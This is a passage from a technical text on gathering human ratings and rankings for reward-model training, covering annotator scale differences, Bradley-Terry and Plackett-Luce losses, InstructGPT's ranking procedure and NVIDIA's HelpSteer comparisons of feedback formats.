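|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.75 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Either one, minus their own mean | +1.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −1.75 | 0 |

Ann scores every summary three points higher than Ben does, but they agree on the order of the summaries and the gaps between them. If a developer prepares data for KTO by labeling scores of 5 and above as good, C becomes a good example under Ann's ratings, while B becomes a bad one under Ben's.

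The problem gets worse when annotators rate different responses. If only Ann rates C and only Ben rates B, C gets a 6 and B gets a 4. C looks better by two points, though both prefer B.

Subtracting each person's mean fixes this. Suppose Ann and Ben have each rated many similar summaries, with the same means as in the table. Ann's 6 for C becomes +0.25 and Ben's 4 for B becomes +1.25, so B ranks above C.

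But subtracting each annotator's mean assumes that the annotators rated equally good batches. Suppose two annotators use the scale in the same way, but one receives four strong summaries and scores them 6, 6, 7 and 7, while the other receives four weak ones and scores them 2, 2, 3 and 3. Their means are 6.5 and 2.5. Subtracting these means removes the real difference between the batches and ranks some weak summaries above strong ones, since a strong summary scored 6 becomes −0.5 and a weak one scored 3 becomes +0.5. Assigning responses at random makes this less likely, but when each person rates only a few, one annotator can still get a better batch by luck.

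A safer approach is to have annotators rate some of the same responses. If Ann and Ben both score a summary, its quality can't explain the gap between their scores. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, uses this overlap to estimate quality and severity together. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, the chances of a response getting score $k$ and the score just below it are related by

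$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the response, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the attribute, and $\rho$ is the annotator's severity. (This $\rho$ has nothing to do with the original model's probabilities in earlier formulas.) Each annotator has their own $\tau_k$ for every step of the scale, so steps can differ in size and the model can represent someone who avoids the extremes. Ben would have a higher $\rho$ than Ann, and the same quality would lead to lower scores from him.

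Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted this model to the news-summary ratings. Three of the 15 annotators were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale. A simpler model with no terms for annotators had already changed the order of the systems that wrote the summaries, moving one trained on human feedback above one trained on reference summaries. Adding the annotator terms changed the order further. The new order isn't necessarily more accurate, but a developer who compares raw averages may be partly comparing annotators.

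This method would be hard to apply to HelpSteer2. With about 1,000 annotators, the same people rarely rated the same set of responses, so there was little overlap for estimating how harshly each person rated.

Correcting for differences between raters' scales can be worse than making no correction when there are too few ratings. John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, tried adjusting for reviewers' different scales and "generally found it significantly harmful". People's scales may also differ by more than a constant, in which case subtracting a single number can't correct the difference. For example, one person's 2 might correspond to another's 1, and the first person's 3 to the other's 9.

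### Wang and Shah's case for keeping the scores

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that even if people's scales differ in arbitrary ways, keeping only the order in which each person put the responses and discarding the numbers throws away useful information.

In the simplest case, two reviewers are randomly assigned one item each to score. Each reviewer can use any scale that is strictly increasing, meaning that the same person always gives a better item a higher score. Neither reviewer has scored both items, so there are no rankings to use, and anyone relying on rankings can only guess which item is better, with a 50% chance of being right.

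Picking the item with the higher score doesn't reliably improve on this. If Ann and Ben get summaries B and C, it picks whichever one Ann rated, so it is right only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of scales. Their solution is to pick the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the two scores:

$$P(\text{pick the higher score}) = \frac{1 + w(g)}{2}$$

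Here $g$ is the gap and $w$ is any strictly increasing function between 0 and 1, such as $g/(1+g)$.

In the earlier example of summaries B and C, if Ann rates C and Ben rates B, C scores 6 and B scores 4. The gap is 2, so the rule picks C with probability 5/6 and is right only 1/6 of the time. If Ann rates B and Ben rates C, B scores 7 and C scores 3. The gap is 4, so the rule correctly picks B 9/10 of the time. The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right about 53% of the time overall.

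The gap between two reviewers' scores tends to be larger when the more generous reviewer gets the better item, because generosity and quality then push the scores apart instead of partly canceling out. A rule that gives more weight to large gaps than to small ones will therefore be right slightly more than half the time, even though nobody knows which reviewer is more generous.

Wang and Shah extend the result to larger groups by pairing off the scores, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote. Comparing the two items' mean or median scores can't guarantee better results than guessing, however many reviewers there are. This is a worst-case result, but averages can work well when reviewers' scales are similar. Wang and Shah also prove that scores can beat any method based on rankings when each reviewer rates a random pair from a longer list and every true order of that list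 is equally likely.

The protection reduces accuracy. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated reviewers, picking the higher score would always have been right, but the randomised rule removed only about a quarter of the errors that come from guessing. When one reviewer was biased, it removed about 9%.

The assumptions also don't fit annotation perfectly. On a strictly increasing scale, items of different quality never get the same score, but Ann gave both A and C a 6, and crowded scales constantly produce such ties. A reviewer whose standards drift doesn't have one fixed scale, though the two-item result still holds with some random noise. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind, and they caution that people doing quick online tasks may give scores that contradict their own rankings. According to Fageot and colleagues, most published studies favour comparisons over ratings,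 and Wang and Shah's is the only one they know of that argues the opposite.

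## Ranking responses against each other

Ann scored every meeting-note summary three points higher than Ben did, but both put the summaries in the same order. Neither needs to know what a 6 means to rank them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual case for asking people to compare responses. Someone may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be sure which of two responses is more accurate. Comparisons may not lose much information either, since on synthetic tasks Ziegler and colleagues found them almost as useful as absolute numbers.

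### Pairs, winners and full orders

Picking the best of several responses gives more information than a single pairwise comparison. If Ann picks B from summaries A, B, C and D, we learn that she prefers B to each of the others, but she would have to rank all four to show how she orders the other three.

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, calculated how many judgements of each kind are needed to recover the true order of a set of items, assuming that people perceive quality with some random error. They proved that learning the order from winners alone is intrinsically harder than learning it from full rankings, and that the difficulty depends on the item least likely to win. In the earlier example, with reward scores of 1 for A, 2 for B, 0.5 for C and −1 for D, D would come first only 3% of the time. A developer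 who recorded only winners would need many choices to place D, whereas every full ranking includes its position. This matters less to a developer who only wants to find the best response. The theory also assumes that people judge the same items repeatedly, but most candidate sets get only a few annotators.

In a less common format, people compare responses to different prompts. Two responses to the same prompt are often close in quality and so hard to rank. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives an example in which quality follows a bell curve and annotators label only about 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so in theory annotators should label more of those pairs correctly. But comparing a wedding toast with tax advice may be harder than comparing two toasts, which would reduce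 the gain.

### How OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure behind InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. To screen applicants, it had them flag sensitive text, rank responses and write answers to delicate prompts, and it looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and rankings. It gave the contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

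The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. Customers had submitted some 26,600 of them through OpenAI's online Playground, and the contractors wrote the other 6,600. For each prompt, a contractor received between four and nine responses. The contractor first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. A second screen then showed all the responses together, and the contractor ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model.

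A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs are correlated because they come from one person's reading of one set of texts. If Ann ranks the summaries B, A, C, D, then "B over A" and "A over C" already imply "B over C". If she overlooks the wrong deadline in C and ranks C first, that one mistake reverses two pairs, "B over C" and "A over C".

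OpenAI first shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset, treating each pair as a separate judgement. A response ranked among nine appears in eight pairs, so the reward model could train on the same text eight times in a single pass through the data. It *overfitted*, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

The fix was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. The reward model scores each response once, the program calculates the loss for every pair from those scores, and all the pairs contribute to a single update. This also takes much less compute, because nine responses need only nine scores, rather than new ones for each of the 36 pairs. Each step covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. The reward model no longer overfitted on the first pass and predicted new comparisons much better, but it still overfitted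 quickly on further passes.

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A group that had produced none of it agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. OpenAI also split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups whose data they had trained on. The models therefore predicted a new contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor would have.

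Contractors like those who ranked the training responses preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Ties and "neither is valid"

OpenAI encouraged contractors to tie responses of similar quality, then dropped the ties from training. When Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected comparisons for HelpSteer2-Preference, they gave annotators no way to call two responses equal, because they wanted people to look closely at small differences instead of staying neutral. For 22% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better, and their judgements averaged out to about zero. NVIDIA excluded those pairs, so neither company's reward model was trained on the pairs that people found hardest to separate.

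A developer could keep tied pairs by counting a tie as half a win for each response, which would train the reward model to bring the two scores together. Without that training signal, the model may score two equally good responses far apart. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public test of reward models, checks for this with questions that have several right answers, such as a request for a prime number below ten (2, 3, 5 or 7). A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scored 7 far above 3 could train a language model to answer 7 every time.

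NVIDIA kept its "Neither response is valid" option in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair, and NVIDIA removed the pair if even one chose this option.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a human audit with four labels: A, B, tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". The fourth label doesn't distinguish two wrong answers, which are evidence about the models, from an item that nobody can judge, which may just be a bad question.

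### Turning a ranking into a loss

Suppose each response has a hidden score $r$, which an annotator perceives with a random error. The annotator picks the response that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the difference between two errors follows the logistic curve, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The chance that the annotator picks response $w$ over response $l$ is then $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

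Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for the highest probability into a search for the lowest loss. Each pair contributes $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. For a ranking of $K$ responses, Ouyang and colleagues average over all the pairs:

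$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{w \text{ above } l}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Without the average, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Suppose an annotator ranks the summaries B, A, C, D, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.

| Pair | Gap in scores | Predicted chance of this result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 |
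| B over D | 3 | 95% | 0.049 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| A over D | 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 |

The mean loss is about 0.228. A model that gave every response the same score would predict 50% for every pair and have a loss of 0.693.

Training on a pair moves its two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong result. That probability is 0.38 for A and C but only 0.05 for B and D, so training changes the scores most for pairs that the model gets wrong or is unsure about.

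### Why the scores have no zero point

Adding 10 to every score gives the summaries scores of 12, 11, 10.5 and 9. The gaps between scores don't change, so the predicted chances don't either, and the mean loss is still 0.228. The ranking therefore gives the reward model no information about whether B is excellent or just the least bad of four poor summaries.

The shift can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such shifts don't change which model is best under the penalised reward used in RLHF. The missing zero point is therefore harmless in principle as long as training only compares responses to the same prompt. It becomes a problem when someone has to decide whether the best available response is good enough to use.

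Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted all of the InstructGPT reward model's scores by the same amount, so that answers written by contractors averaged zero. A single shift can't correct scores that are off by a different unknown amount for each prompt. Contractors also scored answers from 1 to 7 before ranking them, which gave absolute judgements, but the ranking loss doesn't use those scores.

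*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether, when people only compare responses, there is any true numerical reward to recover or only an order.

One way to get a zero point is to let annotators reject the whole candidate set and to learn from the rejections instead of deleting them. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as one more option, with a score fixed at zero:

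$$P(\text{pick } i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

With scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the chance that an annotator rejects all four summaries is about 8%. Lowering every score by 5 keeps the order the same but raises that chance to 92%. Because the shift now changes the model's predictions, the annotators' choices can determine the zero point. A response with a positive score is acceptable for its prompt. The standard can vary from prompt to prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't accept in a factual answer.

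Rho and Lee wanted to improve *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and a reward model chooses the one to show. On a film-review sentiment task, the number of unacceptable responses shown more than doubled as $N$ rose from 1 to 32, presumably because more samples gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. A cautious version of their method, which holds back any response that doesn't meet a calibrated threshold, cut these failures by 70%. However, the system sometimes has no response to show and needs a fallback, such as passing the question to a human agent.

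They also warn developers against rebalancing the data when annotators reject a large share of the sets. A high rejection rate is evidence that the language model is doing badly, and removing some of the rejections would move the zero point.

### How much information a ranking holds

Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders. If all of them are equally likely, identifying one takes $\log_2 24 = 4.58$ bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, but together they carry less than six bits because they aren't independent. Six independent yes-or-no answers would have 64 possible combinations, and 40 of those contain a contradiction that can't occur in a ranking, such as B over A, A over C and C over B. The difference grows with the number of responses, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits.

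| Record for four responses | Possible records | Most it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 bit |
| The best of the four | 4 | 2 bits |
| A full order, no ties | 24 | 4.58 bits |
| A full order, ties allowed | 75 | 6.23 bits |
| Four ratings from 1 to 7 | 2,401 | 11.23 bits |

By this count, four ratings can hold more than twice as much information as a ranking of the same responses. But these figures are maximums, which a format reaches only if every possible record is equally likely and depends entirely on the responses.

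If an annotator uses only the scores 5, 6 and 7, the most information the ratings can carry drops to 6.34 bits, and some of that reflects only whether the annotator is generous, like Ann, or severe, like Ben.

Noise also reduces the information in a comparison. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and people made mistakes independently, each contractor would pick the better response about 84% of the time. A comparison with that error rate carries only about 0.36 bits, out of a maximum of one. This is a rough estimate because real pairs vary in difficulty.

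### Fitting the whole order at once

The *Plackett-Luce model* gives a probability to a complete ranking, so a developer doesn't have to split it into pairs. It treats ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

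Here $y_1$ is the response in first place and $\succ$ means "ranks above". With the same scores as before, B has a 61% chance of coming first. A then has a 57% chance of beating C and D, and C has an 82% chance of beating D. Multiplying these chances gives the order B, A, C, D a probability of 29%, compared with 4% if all 24 orders were equally likely. The first factor alone is the best-of-four formula that Ziegler and colleagues used, and with two responses the model becomes Bradley-Terry. The model has no zero point either, because adding 10 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same amount.

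In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared fitting the whole ranking at once with OpenAI's method of splitting it into pairs. They proved that both methods arrive at the right scores with enough data, but that fitting the whole ranking gives estimates that vary less when there are many rankings. Their proof covers reward models in which only the last layer learns, whereas OpenAI trained the whole network. Splitting a ranking treats its pairs as separate pieces of evidence, and Haldar and colleagues argue that this discards the structure of the original order. OpenAI's batching stopped the overfitting but still treated the pairs as separate evidence. Pairs remain the usual format for preference training.

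Full rankings also help when annotators want different things. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers need rankings of three or more responses to identify the mix of preferences among annotators, because pairwise data alone can't reveal it.

Plackett-Luce makes the strong assumption that each response is a separate competitor, even if it is an exact copy of another. Suppose annotators choose between A and B, with scores of 1 and 2, and pick A 27% of the time. Adding an exact copy of B lowers A's predicted chance of coming first to 16%. But if 27% of annotators prefer A for its extra detail, a second copy of B won't change their minds. Responses sampled from a single model are often near-copies, so this problem could easily come up in practice.

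### When the data fit Bradley-Terry

Training produces scores from any set of comparisons, even if the formula doesn't describe how people chose. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows when the formula does describe their choices. Hidden scores can reproduce the preferences only if the odds are consistent across pairs. In the example, the odds of B beating A are 2.72 to 1 and the odds of A beating C are 1.65 to 1, so the odds of B beating C must be the product of the two, 4.48 to 1.

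One way to get preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model is to draw each pair's winner from one pile of responses to a prompt and its loser, independently, from another pile of responses to the same prompt. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners' pile to its share of the losers' pile. If a summary makes up 40% of the winners and 10% of the losers, its score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A developer can set this up by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. Real comparisons may be produced differently, but whenever Bradley-Terry fits a set of preferences, some pair of piles would produce the same preferences.

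The condition may not hold when an annotator makes the winner by editing the loser. If the annotator corrects the deadline in C to make E, for example, E depends heavily on the choice of C as the starting point. Pukdee and colleagues cite edited pairs as a case where Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model. Such pairs can still be useful, but developers have less reason to trust the predicted probabilities.

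Cycles break the rule outright. Suppose an annotator compares three of the summaries, two at a time:

- A beats B, because both are accurate and A has more detail.
- B beats C, because the two are so alike in length that the different deadlines stand out, and the annotator checks the note.
- C beats A, because C has the three sentences the prompt asked for, and the annotator misses the date in A's longer text.

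Each choice makes some sense, but no set of scores can represent all three. The first two require A to score higher than B and B higher than C, so A must score higher than C, but the third requires the opposite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* likewise explains that cycles arise when different qualities dominate different comparisons. An annotator who ranked the three summaries together couldn't have recorded a cycle, because that format requires a single order.

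*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which studies language models' own choices, shows that mixing several coherent orders can also produce a cycle in a dataset, so a cycle doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

If each winner in this cycle took its pair 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model would give A, B and C the same score and predict 50% for every pair. More data wouldn't help. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the formula doesn't fit, training moves towards the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted chances are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more, so the result depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to have compared.

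In simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted chances were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 points when they didn't. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so stable scores don't prove that Bradley-Terry fits the data.

Other models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each response several numbers and uses them to calculate a separate score for each pair. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of that score. But a cycle has no best response for training to aim at. Rafailov and colleagues mention an alternative goal from earlier research, a strategy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. For the cycle above, that strategy would give A, B and C a third of the time each.

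### How many comparisons it takes

Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits the data, a reward model learns much faster from some datasets than from others. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to two properties, margin and connectivity.

The *margin* is the difference between two responses' true scores. If a reward model's estimate of the margin is off by 0.9 points, it still ranks the responses correctly when the true margin is 1 point, but the same error can reverse them when the true margin is 0.1.

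*Connectivity* describes how well the comparisons link the responses that the reward model will later judge. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, they never establish whether B is better than C. In the simplest case, where each item on a fixed list has its own score, connectivity is zero when the comparisons split into unlinked groups like this. A neural network can apply some of what it learns from one text to another, so the researchers use a more general definition that accounts for the type of model.

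Their guarantee combines the two properties. For any gap $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P(|\Delta|\ge k)\;-\;\frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\lambda}$$

The first term is the share of test pairs with a true gap $\Delta$ of at least $k$. In the second, $\lambda$ is connectivity, $D$ is a constant, and $C_n$ depends on how flexible the model is. $C_n$ shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the same guarantee then takes four times as many comparisons if connectivity halves, and sixteen times as many if every gap halves. This is a worst-case bound, so actual training may need far fewer.

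In simulations, very weak and very strong losing responses both led to low connectivity, which went with poor accuracy. Raising connectivity helped only when the gaps between responses were already large enough to learn. These results are relevant to the dispute over whether active selection should favour near-ties or large gaps, since a dataset containing only one or the other could leave many responses poorly linked.

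The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same general instructions from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Margin the model learned | Connectivity to the test (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

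SHP, a collection from online forums, beat the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF even though it had only about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. Four datasets are too few to show how much each property matters.

A developer can calculate connectivity before choosing between datasets if they know what kinds of prompts and responses the reward model will judge. The true margin is harder to use, because measuring it requires the scores that the developer is trying to learn from the comparisons.

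## Where ratings and rankings disagree, and which trains better models

A developer can turn ratings into a ranking, but it often differs from the one people give when they compare outputs directly. If Ann gives summary B a 7 and summary A a 6, her scores imply that she prefers B, yet she may pick A when she sees the two side by side. The formats are therefore not interchangeable, and a developer can't choose between them on price alone.

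### The same responses, judged both ways

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions, and checked how often the two matched. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated single responses from 1 to 7. Others saw two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the judgements. They then converted each pair of ratings to a comparison, so that a 5 and a 4 became a win for the response rated 5, and two 5s became "equal".

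Over 500 pairs, the ratings and the direct comparisons gave different verdicts 59.4% of the time.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In most of the disagreements, one method gave a winner and the other a tie (45.0% of all pairs). The ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other in only 14.2% of pairs (7.8% plus 6.4%). When both methods gave a winner, they picked the same one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

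Ties depend heavily on the design of the task. On the comparison screen, the researchers told people to use the "equal" option sparingly, while people rating single responses couldn't know that two matching scores would count as a tie. Rounding probably added more ties. When measuring agreement between annotators, the researchers averaged three people's scores and rounded to a whole number, so averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both become 5.

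Agreement was still poor. The two methods' verdicts matched 40.6% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance, given how often each method produced each verdict. Cohen's κ was therefore about 0.11.

But 13 workers gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons, so some of the disagreement is between people and not between formats. When the researchers checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point whenever only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons was 63.1%. (The rule is generous, since chance alone would give about 56%.) So changing both the format and the people produced about as much disagreement as changing the person alone. A lone annotator is noisier than a panel of three, and two panels using the same format would presumably agree more often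 than this, so format may well have some effect, but it can't explain the whole 59.4%.

Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 do both the rating and the ranking, so differences between people could not explain any disagreement. Its ratings and rankings disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs. However, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its choice flipped, so many of its ties reflect sensitivity to order. Its ratings and rankings favored opposite responses in only 8.9% of pairs.

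One of the human reversals suggests how format could matter. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with many rules about length and wording. One response asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a short story about someone asking for a sip of the juice. Both broke the rules. Three people rated the plain response 4, 4 and 5, while three who rated the story gave it 2, 1 and 2 and listed the rules it broke. But two of the three people who compared the responses chose the story, one of them because it "manages to make a riddle out of it".

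Someone rating a single response can only check it against the instructions, but someone comparing two responses that both break the rules may stop counting violations and pick the more enjoyable one. Similarly, a person rating summary A would probably mark it down for having five sentences, while a person comparing A with B might notice B's flat prose first. A few examples can't show how ratings and rankings usually differ, though. The researchers write in their abstract that people rate dense responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare, which is nearly the opposite of what happened here.

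The researchers also asked people to rate both responses while seeing them together. The order implied by these ratings disagreed with the order from rating the responses separately 58% of the time. So seeing the other response may matter more than whether the annotator records a number or a choice.

### Tests that favour their own format

Bansal and colleagues then tested which format trains better models. They trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings and another on 46,500 comparisons, all made by GPT-3.5 because human judgements were too expensive at that scale. Alpaca wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People judged the selected responses against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, once by comparing the two and once by rating each one. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added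 to Alpaca's win rate.

| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The human results support only half of the researchers' conclusion that each way of testing favours the model trained in the same way. Training on comparisons leads by 5.9 points when people compare outputs, but training on ratings leads by only 0.7 points when people rate them. With 553 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about four points. A developer who tested only by comparing would decide that comparisons train much better models, while one who tested only by rating would see no real difference.

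The full crossover appears when GPT-3.5 is the judge. With a different kind of reward model, training on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the outputs and lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. The crossover also appeared when the researchers converted the ratings to pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the cause seems to be the judgements themselves. But GPT-3.5 also supplied the training data, so these tests partly measure how well each reward model imitates GPT-3.5. The human results are therefore more informative, though less tidy.

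A developer choosing between ratings and rankings should therefore test with both, and preferably add a check that uses neither, such as whether the deadline in each summary matches the one in the note.

### NVIDIA's matched test

Bansal and colleagues used different people and different amounts of training data for each format. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems in HelpSteer2-Preference. After rating both responses to a prompt for HelpSteer2, each annotator chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a short justification.

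Here the ratings and preferences agreed closely. The direction and strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, and in 93.4% of the strongest preferences the scores differed by three or four points. Some of this agreement is probably due to people trying to be consistent, since someone who has just given B a 4 and D a 1 is unlikely to say that D is better. The design is good for comparing how the two formats affect a model trained on them, but not for finding out whether people judge differently when they use only one.

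The comparisons did add some detail, since annotators consistently favoured one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But that figure probably overstates how often the responses really differed. Annotators could not declare a tie, so three choosing at random would all pick the same response 25% of the time. Keeping only the three closest judgements makes chance agreement even more likely, because any five choices between two responses include at least three that match.

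### What the filtering threw away

Before filtering, κ for the comparisons was only 0.489. NVIDIA recorded each judgement as a number from −3 (the left-hand response is much better) to 3 (the right-hand response is much better), with no zero. As with the ratings, it kept the three closest judgements and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which still span four points, so NVIDIA would drop the pair. The filtering removed 10% of pairs and raised κ to 0.843.

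Removing the 22% of remaining pairs whose judgements averaged about zero raised κ to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. Because the three judgements for each pair were no more than two points apart, they could average about zero only when people disagreed about which response was slightly better.

As with ratings, this rule can discard the judgment of a careful annotator who disagrees with the others. It also removes pairs on which people wanted different things. If half the annotators strongly prefer A for its detail and half strongly prefer B for its brevity, the rule drops the pair, and the reward model never learns that readers disagree about length.

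NVIDIA has some evidence that the filtering helps. Its best model before a final adjustment scored 93.7 on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7 when NVIDIA put the widely disputed pairs back, and to 92.3 when it also used every judgement instead of the three closest to each other. But every RewardBench question has one designated winner, such as working code over broken code, so the scores can improve when noise is removed but don't measure whether legitimate disagreement was lost.

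### A tie between formats, and a small gain from using both

NVIDIA trained every reward model in the next table from the same Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
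| Weighted comparisons, then ratings | 92.2 |

Ratings and comparisons train about equally good models, but only when training uses the recorded strength of each preference. NVIDIA concludes that the format matters less than making full use of what annotators recorded.

Training on ratings and then on comparisons did best. A second round on the same ratings, converted to pairs, added nothing, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The order also mattered, because a model trained first on comparisons gives scores from about −35 to 5, and training it next on ratings from 0 to 4 starts with very large errors.

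The gain from combining ratings and rankings is less certain than the tie between them. RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so a gain of 0.7 points is roughly 20 questions. For each model, NVIDIA tried several training settings and saved versions, then reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which makes small differences harder to trust. After submitting the paper, it also learned that 42 training prompts shared a run of seven words with test prompts. Without those 42 prompts, the combined model scored 93.3, only 0.3 above the published score for ratings alone.

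NVIDIA also used DPO to train the Llama model directly, once on the comparisons and once on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on three public tests.

| Test | What the judge does | Before training | Ratings as pairs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Scores each response from 1 to 10 | 8.22 | 8.61 | 8.66 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compares two responses | 38.1% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
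| Arena Hard | Compares two responses | 55.7% | 47.7% | 52.8% |

NVIDIA takes this as support for collecting comparisons directly when the training method needs pairs. That seems right, although even training on the comparisons lowered the Arena Hard score. The two datasets give nearly equal results on the test that uses ratings but very different results on the two that use comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. The tests also have different prompts, so this is only suggestive. It also isn't a fair test of ratings themselves, because converting them to pairs discards the ties and the scale.

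### Harder tests and newer data

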